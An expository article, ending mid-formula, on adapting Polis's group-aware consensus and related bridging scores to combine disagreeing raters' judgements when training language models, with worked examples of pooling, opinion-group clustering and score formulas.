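# Polis-Style Bridging Scores for Combining Conflicting Human Feedback in Language Model Training

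## Preference training, disagreement among raters, and Polis

A bridging score is high when people who usually disagree support the same statement. The best-known example comes from Polis, an online consultation tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements and then searches for statements with support in every group. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem. They collect judgements from many people who disagree, but they need one target for training. An aggregator is a rule that turns many people's judgements into one score, ranking or training target, and a bridging score could serve as one.

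### How developers train a model on preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. This gives the model wide knowledge but does not specifically train it to be useful. Preference training comes afterwards and relies on judgements from people called raters.

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors first wrote example answers, which the team trained the model to imitate. To save time when comparing the model's own responses, the contractors then ranked four to nine at once; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

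From those comparisons the team fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The fit rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and this depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that A should win 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible under the formula.

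The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards text that scores higher. Without a constraint, this process tends to produce odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty.

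Direct preference optimisation trains the language model without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the exact best solution to "reward minus penalty", which is the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Rearranging this solution gives a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that is identical for every response to that prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so developers can apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model's own probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages. The method still uses the same comparisons and formula as reward-model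 training, so it combines raters in the same way.

Constitutional AI replaces some human judgements with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used roughly ten short principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, the model criticises its own answer to a harmful request against one principle, rewrites the answer, and repeats this with other principles. The developers then train on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model uses a principle to pick the better of two responses. The developers then train a reward model in the usual way on these picks and on human comparisons about helpfulness. Anthropic still uses written principles, and gives behaviour in line with Claude's constitution as an aim of the training behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

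### What pooling does to a minority

Pooled training, the ordinary practice, fits one reward model to all raters' comparisons as if they came from one person. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe reward models as trained on the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers, which leaves open whose values the models encode.

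Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. The best Bradley-Terry fit then gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred, matching the observed share, so A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Now suppose there are ten such pairs, on ten different questions, and raters split 70 to 30 on each. If a different 30 raters dissent each time, a typical rater is in the majority on about seven questions. But the same 30 could dissent every time, say the members of one religious community, who are then in the minority on all ten questions while the other 70 raters never are. The two datasets differ only in which rater made each choice, and pooled training discards that information, so the fitted gap is 0.85 on every question in both cases.

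The reinforcement learning step can then make the loss worse. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability, the exact solution above gives odds of A against B after training of (0.7/0.3) raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the odds are 70 to 30, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives the answer that 30 people preferred. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn of this magnification in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how voting theory applies to this kind of training. They also note that many developers replace each split with its majority verdict before fitting anything, so a 70–30 split enters training as a plain win for A.

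With more than two responses, pooled training ranks them by Borda count instead of simple majority rule, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Borda counts can favour compromise. Suppose the 70 raters rank five responses A, C, D, E, B, and the 30 rank them B, C, D, E, A. Response A is preferred to each rival by 70% of raters, so its count is 0.70. Response C is preferred to A by 30%, to B by 70%, and to D and E by everyone, which averages 0.75. C therefore wins, although it is the first choice of neither camp and the second choice of both. This is a real point in favour of pooling, which anyone proposing a bridging score should grant. But how well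 the minority fares can depend on which other responses are in the pool. Without D and E, which nobody much wanted, A beats C by 0.70 to 0.50.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families, and most prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on these preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out of its answers. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

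Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions, yet the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, a rate the team considered high for such a complex task. The team also divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices in the group left out. The small drop suggests that chance differences between raters do little harm, but it is weak evidence about blocs of like-minded raters. Unless someone forms the groups by opinion, a like-minded minority ends up spread across all five and outvoted in each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a specific set of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

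### Polis and the idea of bridging

Polis keeps a record of who gave each judgment, which pooled training discards. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, date its development to 2012. An organiser poses an open question, and participants answer with short statements in their own words. Other participants see the statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. There are no reply threads, which keeps the conversation from turning into an argument. The software uses only the votes, and no demographic data, to find opinion groups, which are clusters of participants who vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the tool, lists finding common ground as one purpose of these groups. Polis ranks statements for that purpose by group-aware consensus (GAC), the product of the estimated agreement rates in all the groups.

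Polis became known through its use in Taiwan. In 2015 the facilitators of vTaiwan, a public regulation-drafting process that civic technologists had helped set up, used it to invite taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public to discuss how the country should treat the ride-hailing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of participants who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.

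Two opinion groups appeared, one for Uber and one against. They split over whether Uber was adequately regulated and whether its drivers were safer. Both backed mandatory liability insurance, fair regulation and using Uber's arrival to improve taxi services. Agreement depended heavily on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could be better. Somebody had to write the version both sides could accept, and a poll with fixed questions might never have included it.

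The general idea of bridging got its name from work on social media, about a decade after Polis began. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) defines the term as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides, and contrasts it with engagement-based ranking, which favours whatever people are most likely to click on, watch or argue with. In Ovadya's example, members of two parties react to four posts. An engagement ranking would show a member of the green party what other greens liked, while a bridging ranking would put first the one post that both parties liked, even though it came from the other party. Ovadya cites Polis as an existing example of bridging, along with Birdwatch, the Twitter experiment that became Community Notes, in which users add context to posts.

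An earlier working paper by Ovadya for Harvard's Belfer Center called the two kinds of ranking "centripetal" and "centrifugal". *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) argued against it in February 2022. Large platforms have since made some use of bridging, though Nieman Lab notes that Facebook and X have kept it out of their main feeds.

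In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the goal of bridging as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, and say this does not mean getting everyone to believe the same things. A score computed from votes measures only whether people who differ approve of a statement. Two groups can approve of the same statement for opposite reasons without understanding each other any better.

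### Majority support, support in every group, and a fair share

Once developers know which raters vote together, they have to decide what to use that knowledge for. Three possible aims are easy to confuse. Suppose an opinion group of 70 raters and another of 30 vote on three statements.

| Statement | Agree, larger group (of 70) | Agree, smaller group (of 30) | Agree, all (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
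| P | 66 | 3 | 69 |
| Q | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| R | 7 | 28 | 35 |

P ranks first if the aim is majority support, even though only three of its votes came from the smaller group. Bridging scores are meant to find support in every group, and by that standard Q ranks first, because about two thirds of each group voted for it, although it has four fewer votes than P overall.

R does badly by either standard and would be chosen only if the aim were to give each group a fair share of influence. A developer choosing ten principles on that basis would let the larger group decide about seven and the smaller group about three, so the larger group would have to accept some principles it dislikes. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of this for reward models, which involves fitting several models so that their mixture reproduces the observed split among raters. A chatbot that drew on such a mixture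 would give the majority's answer about 70% of the time and the minority's about 30%.

Fair-share rules and bridging scores differ most on questions where the groups simply oppose each other. Each side still gets something under a fair-share rule, but a bridging score may leave nothing to recommend, since no statement does well in both groups. The minority's only gain is then that the majority's favourite scored badly too. Support in every group looks like the better aim for a rule that everybody must live under, but the case for it is weaker where a chatbot can reasonably answer in more than one way.

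### From public statements to a training target

Mathematically, a score built for ranking short public statements could also serve as a target for training a language model. Polis does no language processing, and Small and colleagues point out that people could just as well vote on pictures or audio. People could also vote on paragraphs written by a chatbot.

Developers would face several difficulties in using the result as a reward. Small and colleagues concede that Polis does less well when the task is to rank or prioritise options, and a reward has to rank responses. For a definitive ranking they recommend All Our Ideas, a tool in which people choose between pairs of ideas, much as raters do in preference training. The Uber consultation also ended with only 98 statements, whereas a language model can write an unlimited number of responses. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward has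 to generalise from the few responses, prompts and raters in the data to all the rest. Finally, people in Taiwan read the ranking and then argued about what to do, whereas a training algorithm pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, even when the high score results from a flaw in the scoring.

A bridging score can enter training through the choice of principles or through the reward for responses. Principles are a closer fit because they are short statements, few enough for members of the public to vote on each one. Bai and colleagues admitted choosing their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. An experiment called Collective Constitutional AI later tried this with Polis.

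Using the score as a reward is harder. Raters would vote directly on the chatbot's responses, and a score that is high only when every opinion group approves would replace or adjust the pooled reward. But nearly every response a model writes during training is new, so no rater has voted on it, and developers would have to predict how each group would have voted.

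## Collecting votes and finding opinion groups

A Polis conversation starts with an organiser's question and produces a map of the raters, divided into two to five opinion groups. A bridging score can only be as good as those groups. Much of what shapes the groups happens before clustering, when the organiser writes the opening statements and the software chooses which ones each rater sees.

### Collecting the votes

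The organiser poses the question and writes some opening statements, called seeds, so that the first raters have something to vote on. Raters vote on one statement after another, and they can stop whenever they like or add their own statement of up to 140 characters. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers had prepared a median of 23 seeds.

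Seeds have a disproportionate influence on the groups. They make up only 17.6% of the statements in the median conversation, but they are there from the start, and Small and colleagues note that early statements collect more than their share of votes. Seeds also draw more disagreement. Gelauff found that 29.4% of the votes on opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17.0% for statements that raters wrote. A statement that nobody rejects cannot separate one rater from another, so an organiser who writes provocative seeds influences how raters are grouped.

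Organisers moderate submitted statements under one of two settings. Strict moderation hides each statement until the organiser accepts it, while permissive moderation shows it immediately and lets the organiser remove it later. Gelauff could determine the setting for 115 conversations, of which 59 were strict. Across all the conversations combined, organisers rejected about 45% of the statements raters submitted, although a few very large conversations heavily influence that figure. Polis does not tell raters what happened to their statements.

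An organiser could reject statements to keep out unwelcome opinions. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that already had at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because participants passed on them more often, and disagreement was not clearly higher. It seems that organisers were removing confusing or irrelevant statements more than unpopular ones. But this comparison can't include statements that organisers blocked before anyone voted on them.

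Polis also records each statement's author as agreeing with it, without letting the author vote. Gelauff tested this assumption by predicting each author's stance from the same person's votes on related statements. A prediction was possible for about half of the 14,105 statements, and 18.5% of those predictions were that the author would disagree. The method is rough, so the true share may differ, but people do sometimes write down a view to see how others react. A training team could avoid the problem by asking authors to vote on their own statements.

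### Choosing the next statement

Each time a rater is ready for another statement, the software draws one at random from those that this rater has not yet voted on. The draw is weighted, so a statement with twice the priority of another is twice as likely to come up. If n is the number of votes a statement has received so far, passes included, then

priority = [ a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5)) ]²

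The terms are as follows.

- a is the estimated share of raters who agree, (agrees + 1) / (n + 2). It favours statements that people support.
- p is the estimated share who pass, (passes + 1) / (n + 2). The term 1 − p holds back statements that people skip.
- E is the statement's extremity. Imagine a rater who agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else: E is that rater's distance from the centre of the opinion map. It is large for statements that separate raters from one another.
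- The last term is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and approaches 1.

With the added 1 and 2, a and p both start at one half for a new statement. Squaring the product widens every difference. The table shows the priority of five statements, all with an extremity of 1.

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3 |
| 20 agree | 7.5 |
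| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 2.1 |
| 10 agree, 10 pass | 0.56 |
| 20 disagree | 0.02 |

A new statement is thus about ten times as likely to appear as an evenly split one with 20 votes. If the evenly split statement had an extremity of 3, its priority would quadruple to 8.2 and overtake that of the statement everybody likes. The formula does not apply to "meta-statements", in which an organiser asks about raters themselves (such as whether they own a cat). These have a fixed priority of 49, and Polis ignores them when it forms groups.

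If the first few people to see a statement pass on it, hardly anyone else may get to vote on it. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, frequent passes suggest that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but it is still under discussion whether expert statements also attract passes because of their technical language. A team collecting votes on principles for a chatbot would face this question with a principle about drug doses, for example.

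The formula also gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculated that, if two statements have the same extremity, one with unanimous agreement has 121 times the priority of one with unanimous disagreement after ten votes, and 961 times after 30. In a public consultation meant to find common ground, this saves people from repeatedly voting on ideas that nobody wants. It suits model training less well, because a developer also needs to know with some confidence what every group rejects.

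In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing hides unpopular statements, but this can explain only a few percentage points of that share, which is 80.2% among statements with at least one such vote and 83.6% among those with at least fifty. Perhaps people mostly write things that they expect others to accept.

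Polis has not always used the formula. Before January 2018, every statement had an equal chance of appearing, and a bug restored equal chances between March 2025 and July 2026. Anyone who reuses old Polis votes needs to know which system was running. Gelauff suggests that the bug period could serve as a natural experiment on the effects of routing.

### From votes to a map

Polis codes agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. In this small example of the grouping, six raters have voted on four statements.

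| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rater 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rater 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rater 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rater 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rater 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Polis first drops raters who have cast very few votes, because they clump together in the middle of the map. According to the developers' code notes, a rater needs seven votes, or a vote on every statement if there are fewer than seven statements. Small and colleagues concede that the number seven is somewhat arbitrary. If fewer than 15 raters qualify, the software adds the most active of the others. All six raters therefore stay in, although there are only four statements to vote on.

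Polis then fills each empty cell with the mean of the votes its statement received. If eight raters agree with a statement and two disagree, its mean is 0.6, so everyone who never saw it gets 0.6. The worked example has no empty cells, but in a real vote matrix most cells can be empty, and filling them this way then distorts both the groups and the scores.

The map comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which begins by subtracting each column's mean from every cell in that column. A cell filled in for an unseen statement becomes 0, so it does not push the rater in any direction. The subtraction also gives less weight to agreement with a popular statement, which reveals little about a rater. In the example, S1, S2 and S3 already have a mean of 0, but S4 has a mean of 0.67, so an agree vote on S4 shrinks to 0.33 while rater 6's disagreement grows to −1.67.

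With four statements, each rater is a point in a space of four dimensions. PCA finds the line through that space along which the raters are most spread out, which is the first principal component. Then it finds the line, at right angles to the first, that captures the most of the spread that remains. Polis keeps these two lines as the axes of its map and discards all other dimensions. A rater's position on each axis is a weighted sum of the votes after subtraction, and for this matrix the sums are

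first axis = 0.563 × S1 + 0.563 × S2 − 0.563 × S3 + 0.219 × S4

second axis = −0.126 × S1 − 0.126 × S2 + 0.126 × S3 + 0.976 × S4

The first axis mostly reflects which side a rater takes on S1, S2 and S3, and the second mostly reflects their vote on S4. The resulting positions are as follows.

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 | 1.76 | −0.05 |
| Raters 4 and 5 | −1.62 | 0.70 |
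| Rater 6 | −2.05 | −1.25 |

The first axis accounts for 88% of the variation in the votes and the second for the other 12%. Two axes are enough here because S1, S2 and S3 always go together and the matrix has only two independent patterns. In real conversations, two axes capture much less. In the Taiwanese consultation about Uber, Small and colleagues report 22% for the first axis and 6.2% for the second, so the map on which Polis drew the groups left out more than 70% of the variation.

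### The correction for raters with few votes

Mean-filling places raters with few votes close to the centre whatever their opinions are, because every statement they have not seen contributes 0 to their position. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each rater's position by √(C/c), where C is the total number of statements and c is the number the rater voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original distance from the centre, and someone who voted on seven moves to 3.8 times.

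Suppose a seventh rater joined the example and voted only on S1, agreeing with it. If the axes stayed the same, this rater would land at 0.56 on the first axis, about a third of the way from the centre to raters 1, 2 and 3, who also agreed with S1. The correction doubles that to 1.13. In effect, this assumes that the rater's missing votes would have moved them further in the same direction.

Small and colleagues took the square root because multiplying by C/c placed too much weight on a rater's first few votes. They acknowledged that even with the square root, the correction can overcorrect, because it treats the votes a rater has cast as typical of the rest. Routing tends to show the most divisive statements first, so early votes are likely to be more extreme than later ones. They also reported a bug that counted rejected statements as ones the rater had voted on, which weakened the correction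 in heavily moderated conversations.

### Dividing the map into groups

Polis groups the raters on the map with k-means, a simple clustering method that needs the number of groups, K, in advance. It places K centres on the map, assigns every rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its raters, and repeats the last two steps until no rater changes group.

In the example, K = 2 and the starting centres are on raters 1 and 4. Raters 2 and 3 share rater 1's position, and rater 5 shares rater 4's. Rater 6 is 2.0 from rater 4 and 4.0 from rater 1, so joins rater 4. The centres then move to (1.76, −0.05) and (−1.76, 0.05). Rater 6 is still nearer to the second centre, so the process ends with raters 1, 2 and 3 in one group and raters 4, 5 and 6 in the other. In a large conversation, Polis first forms up to 100 small clusters and then groups those, mainly to reduce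 the data it sends when it redraws the map.

To choose K, Polis runs k-means several times and compares the results by their silhouette scores. For each rater, take the average distance to the other members of the rater's own group and the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The rater's silhouette is

(distance to other group − distance to own group) / (the larger of the two)

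A value near 1 means the rater fits their group well, and a value around 0 means the rater is between groups. The score for a given K is the average of these values over all raters.

With two groups, raters 1, 2 and 3 each score 1 because the distance between them is 0. Raters 4 and 5 are on average 1.0 from their own group and 3.46 from the other, so they each score 0.71. Rater 6 is 2.0 from their own group and 4.0 from the other, so they score 0.5. The average score across all six raters is 0.82.

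With three groups, rater 6 would be alone. The other five would each score 1, and a group of one scores 0 by convention, so the average would be 0.83. Three groups would therefore score narrowly higher than two on silhouette alone, even though the third is a single person who differs from raters 4 and 5 on one statement. Polis avoids this by also limiting K to 2 plus one for every full 12 points clustered, up to a maximum of five, so six raters can form only two groups.

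Polis always returns at least two groups. The silhouette needs a second group to measure distance to, so it cannot test whether the raters form only one. Polis still divides a population that has no real camps, and a high bridging score across the resulting groups would mean little.

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Grossi objects that filling the gaps in this way is crude and that PCA was not made for yes-or-no data. He also doubts whether k-means has the right objective for a deliberation and points to "fair clustering" methods that aim to represent people better. His doubt makes sense, because k-means minimises total distance across all raters, and a small minority adds little to that total. The Computational Democracy Project grants that k-means is old and can find only a limited range of patterns, but values it because the results are fairly predictable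 and easy to interpret. That is a reasonable defence when participants watch the groups form on a screen, but a developer who only wants a training target has less need for those qualities and could use a slower, better method.

### What Gelauff found in 119 conversations

Gelauff searched the web for published Polis data and collected 271 usable conversations with 8.6 million votes. The main analysis covers the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a single clear voting period. The median conversation had 332 raters, 128 statements, 10,449 votes and 32.5 votes per rater, and lasted 11 days. The largest, by the German political movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 raters. The sample contains only conversations whose data someone had put online, so it is not a random sample of Polis use, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

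The observation rate is the share of cells in a vote matrix that hold a vote. A conversation with the median numbers of raters, statements and votes would have a rate of about 25%, counting the statements that organisers rejected. Conversations vary widely, and Gelauff divides most of them into two types. In 48 "exhaustible" conversations, the organiser approved few enough statements for people to vote on all of them, and the median rater voted on 93% of the statements available at the time. In 64 "open-ended" conversations, the median rater voted on 15%. These percentages are approximate because Gelauff had to estimate what was available to each rater.

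People put in about the same effort in both types of conversation. The median first session lasted 226 seconds, and only about 8% of raters came back for another. Yet raters cast 33 votes in the exhaustible conversations and 27 in the open-ended ones. Gelauff suggests that people who can see the end of a list try to reach it. The evidence is mixed, since across all the conversations a 10% longer list went with about 2% more votes per rater, and organisers did not assign the lengths at random. Both findings show that votes per rater do not rise nearly as fast as the number of statements. A training team that wants a nearly full matrix should therefore offer only a few dozen statements.

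The groups were hard to check. Polis publishes the votes and each rater's group, but Gelauff tried running the method on those votes and could not recover the published groups in any meaningful way.

The main reason is that Polis updates the groups throughout the conversation, starting each time from the previous axes and group centres, rather than computing them once from the final votes. A new number of groups must also come out best in four updates in a row before Polis adopts it. This keeps the picture on participants' screens from changing abruptly, but it makes the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived, when the organiser rejected statements and when the software ran. The published files contain only the last state. When Gelauff varied the random starting point, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases, so chance in the starting point is not the explanation.

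Gelauff applied Polis's rules from scratch to the final votes of 112 conversations to see how much this history matters. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine.

| Number of groups | As Polis reported (114 conversations) | Recomputed from final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed groups are more correct. But in more than a third of conversations, the number of groups depended on the steps the software took to find them. Reports on Polis conversations often lead with findings such as a public having "split into two camps", which therefore need some caution.

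Small differences in code can also affect the results. While rewriting the mathematics in another programming language, Polis's developers listed 15 differences between the new version and the old. One was the minimum number of votes a rater needed to be included, which in the new version grew with the number of statements. In a test conversation with 314 statements, the new rule included 428 of 536 raters, and the developers thought that restoring the old rule might bring the number of groups back from three to two.

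Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. A training team should do at least this, since the groups would feed into a model that many people use. The team can compute the groups once from the final votes and publish the exact code. It can then vary the choices that have no firm justification, such as the seven-vote rule, and see which raters change groups.

### Discovered groups, fixed groups or a scale

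A training team can also group people by what they report about themselves instead of by their votes. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, does this. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes its use with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who gave demographic information on entry. The software calculated the percentage of each group that agreed with each statement. Remesh participants do not vote on every statement either, and *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that the platform predicts the missing votes by combining a language model with a statistical model of the votes.

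Fixed groups are easy to explain. They do not change when a few more votes arrive or somebody updates the software, and voters cannot redraw them by coordinating. They also let a developer guarantee that a particular community has its own group. If a chatbot will serve both Israelis and Palestinians, it would be strange to rely on a clustering method that might not separate them.

Their weakness is that people in the same category may disagree with one another. Suppose that raters 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the example live in cities and raters 3 and 6 live in the countryside. Two of the four city raters and one of the two country raters then support statement S1, which is 50% of each group. Grouping by residence therefore shows no division over S1, even though S1 splits the raters into two camps that oppose each other on three of the four statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future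 of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related objection that a statement can bridge two political parties without representing the population as a whole.

Groups found from votes would catch this split, and nobody would have to guess beforehand which characteristics matter or ask raters for sensitive information. They suit questions about chatbot behaviour, where people may not divide by age or party. Whether a chatbot should give blunt advice, for example, may divide people in ways that match no census category. But the groups depend on the seeds, the routing and the version of the code, as described above. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* mentions a compromise in which people are grouped by their answers to a few hand-picked statements. These groups would still be based on opinion, and anyone could reproduce them, but people would then argue about which statements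 to use.

Any single division of the raters can miss something, and Blair, de Raaij and colleagues criticise both Polis and Remesh for relying on one in *The Structure of Bridging*. They propose letting each statement divide the raters into those who approve of it and those who do not, then averaging over all these divisions. In the example, S1, S2 and S3 each separate the two camps, while S4 separates rater 6 from everyone else.

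Community Notes places each rater on a continuous scale estimated from the ratings, rather than in a group. This avoids having to choose K or assign people in the middle to a group. It also preserves differences of degree. On the first axis of the example, rater 6 is at −2.05 and raters 4 and 5 are at −1.62, a difference that is lost when all three are put in the same group. However, a single scale captures only one line of disagreement. It is also harder to explain to the public how a scale took their views into account than to tell them that 70% of people who vote like them supported a principle.

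Fixed groups seem safer when a developer already knows which communities must be able to accept the result, but finding groups from the votes makes more sense when the developer doesn't know which groups disagree. A team can also do both with little extra work by asking raters a few background questions and comparing the two sets of groups. The comparison could show that a statement does well in every discovered group but badly among, say, older raters, which the team would want to know before training on it.

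## Scoring statements by support across groups

Polis calculates a statement's group-aware consensus (GAC) as follows:

GAC = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Both counts cover one group at a time. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose 100 raters, in groups of 70 and 30, all vote on two chatbot responses.

| | Larger group (of 70) | Smaller group (of 30) | Total agrees | GAC |
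|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 66 agree, 67/72 = 0.93 | 6 agree, 7/32 = 0.22 | 72 | 0.20 |
| Response B | 46 agree, 47/72 = 0.65 | 20 agree, 21/32 = 0.66 | 66 | 0.43 |

A has higher total approval, but B has more than twice A's GAC. Without the added 1 and 2, GAC is the probability that two raters, one picked at random from each group, both agree with the statement. Of the 2,100 possible pairs, both raters agree with A in 396 (66 × 6) and with B in 920 (46 × 20).

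The added 1 and 2 start every estimate at one half, as in the routing formula. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* notes that they also prevent division by zero. They hardly change the estimate for a group of 70, but they matter in a tiny group. When every member rejects a response, the group's factor is 1/32 (about 0.03) for a group of 30 and 1/5 (0.2) for a group of three.

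The project designed the score so that one small group, united in opposition, can keep a statement from scoring well even if everyone else supports it. Even a group of three can do this, because its factor of 0.2 caps the whole score at 0.2. But a group that is merely unenthusiastic cannot, because very strong support in another group can make up for its weak support. If 14 of the smaller group agreed with A instead of six, A would overtake B by 0.44 to 0.43, although most of that group would still not support it.

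### The number and size of the groups

The product falls as the number of groups rises, even if agreement stays the same. A statement with 85% agreement in every group scores as follows, ignoring the smoothing.

| Groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Multiplying agreement rates across groups tends to give lower scores when there are more groups. This is harmless within a single conversation, where every statement is scored across the same groups, but it matters when a developer compares scores between conversations or sets a fixed cut-off. If a principle has an agreement rate of 0.85 in every group, a rule that keeps principles scoring above 0.5 would keep it with four groups (0.52) and drop it with five (0.44). The geometric mean, which is the Kth root of the product for K groups, solves the problem because it gives 0.85 in both cases.

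Splitting a group can also change which response wins, and using the geometric mean does not prevent this. Suppose the 70 raters in the larger group disagree among themselves on other questions, so the software splits them into groups of 18, 18, 17 and 17. Their support for A and B is spread as evenly as possible over the four new groups, and nobody changes a vote on either response. A now scores 0.14 and B scores 0.11, so A wins. The product now includes the larger group's high support for A four times, but the smaller group's low support only once. Taking the fifth root of both scores leaves A ahead. This is a problem because Gelauff found that the number of groups often depends on the steps the software took to find them.

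GAC also ignores group size. With groups of 70 and 30 again, suppose one response has the support of 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller, and another has 40% and 90%. Both score 0.36 before smoothing, although 75 people support the first and only 55 support the second. Treating groups equally protects minorities, which is much of the reason for using a bridging score, but it also gives great power to any small cluster the software happens to find.

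*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that the funding platform Gitcoin has used, in which a group's weight is proportional to the square root of its size. Groups of 70 and 30 would get about 60% and 40% of the weight. The argument for the square root is that members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional member adds less independent information. Weyl and colleagues think GAC captures a crucial goal but call the formula "largely ad hoc".

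### Equal rates or equal numbers

In *The Structure of Bridging*, published in February 2026, Blair and colleagues give bridging scores a firmer mathematical basis. They start from two requirements: a statement should score higher if more people approve of it, and also if those people disagree more about other things. Polis and Remesh, the platform that works with fixed groups, use different interpretations of the second requirement.

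Suppose that 100 raters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve of a statement. If 42 in the larger group and 18 in the smaller approve, both approval rates are 0.6 and their product is 0.36. If 30 in each group approve, the rates are 3/7 and 1, and the product is about 0.43, the highest possible with 60 approvals. GAC would therefore rank a statement that 40 of the 70 raters in the larger group reject above one that has 60% support in both groups.

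This follows from counting pairs of supporters with one from each group. Thirty supporters in each group form 900 such pairs, while 42 in one and 18 in the other form only 756. Blair and colleagues call this idea of bridging "connectivity" because each pair connects the groups. Under the alternative, which they call "proportionality", a statement with a given number of supporters bridges best when its approval rate is the same in every group. The two ideas coincide when the groups are equally large.

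Proportionality seems closer to what a developer would want from a rule that applies to everyone, because a response that most of the larger group rejects is hard to call common ground. Connectivity makes more sense for starting a conversation, because it finds statements that put as many people as possible on the same side as someone from the other group.

### The minimum and the p-mean

Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Response A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.66. The statement with 60% support in both groups now scores 0.60, higher than the 0.43 for the one with 30 supporters in each. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) also uses the minimum, on Polis data with two groups, because the minimum reflects shared endorsement. A score based only on how close the two rates are would also reward statements that everyone rejects.

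Under the minimum rule, strong support in one group cannot make up for weak support in another. If 14 members of the smaller group agreed with A, its score would be 0.47, still well below B's. The drawback is that the score depends only on the least supportive group. A response with 14 supporters in the larger group and six in the smaller would score 0.20, the same as A, although A has 52 more supporters.

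Between the minimum and plain majority support lies a family of scores called p-means. For two groups with approval rates a₁ and a₂, where w is the first group's share of all raters,

p-mean = (w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p)

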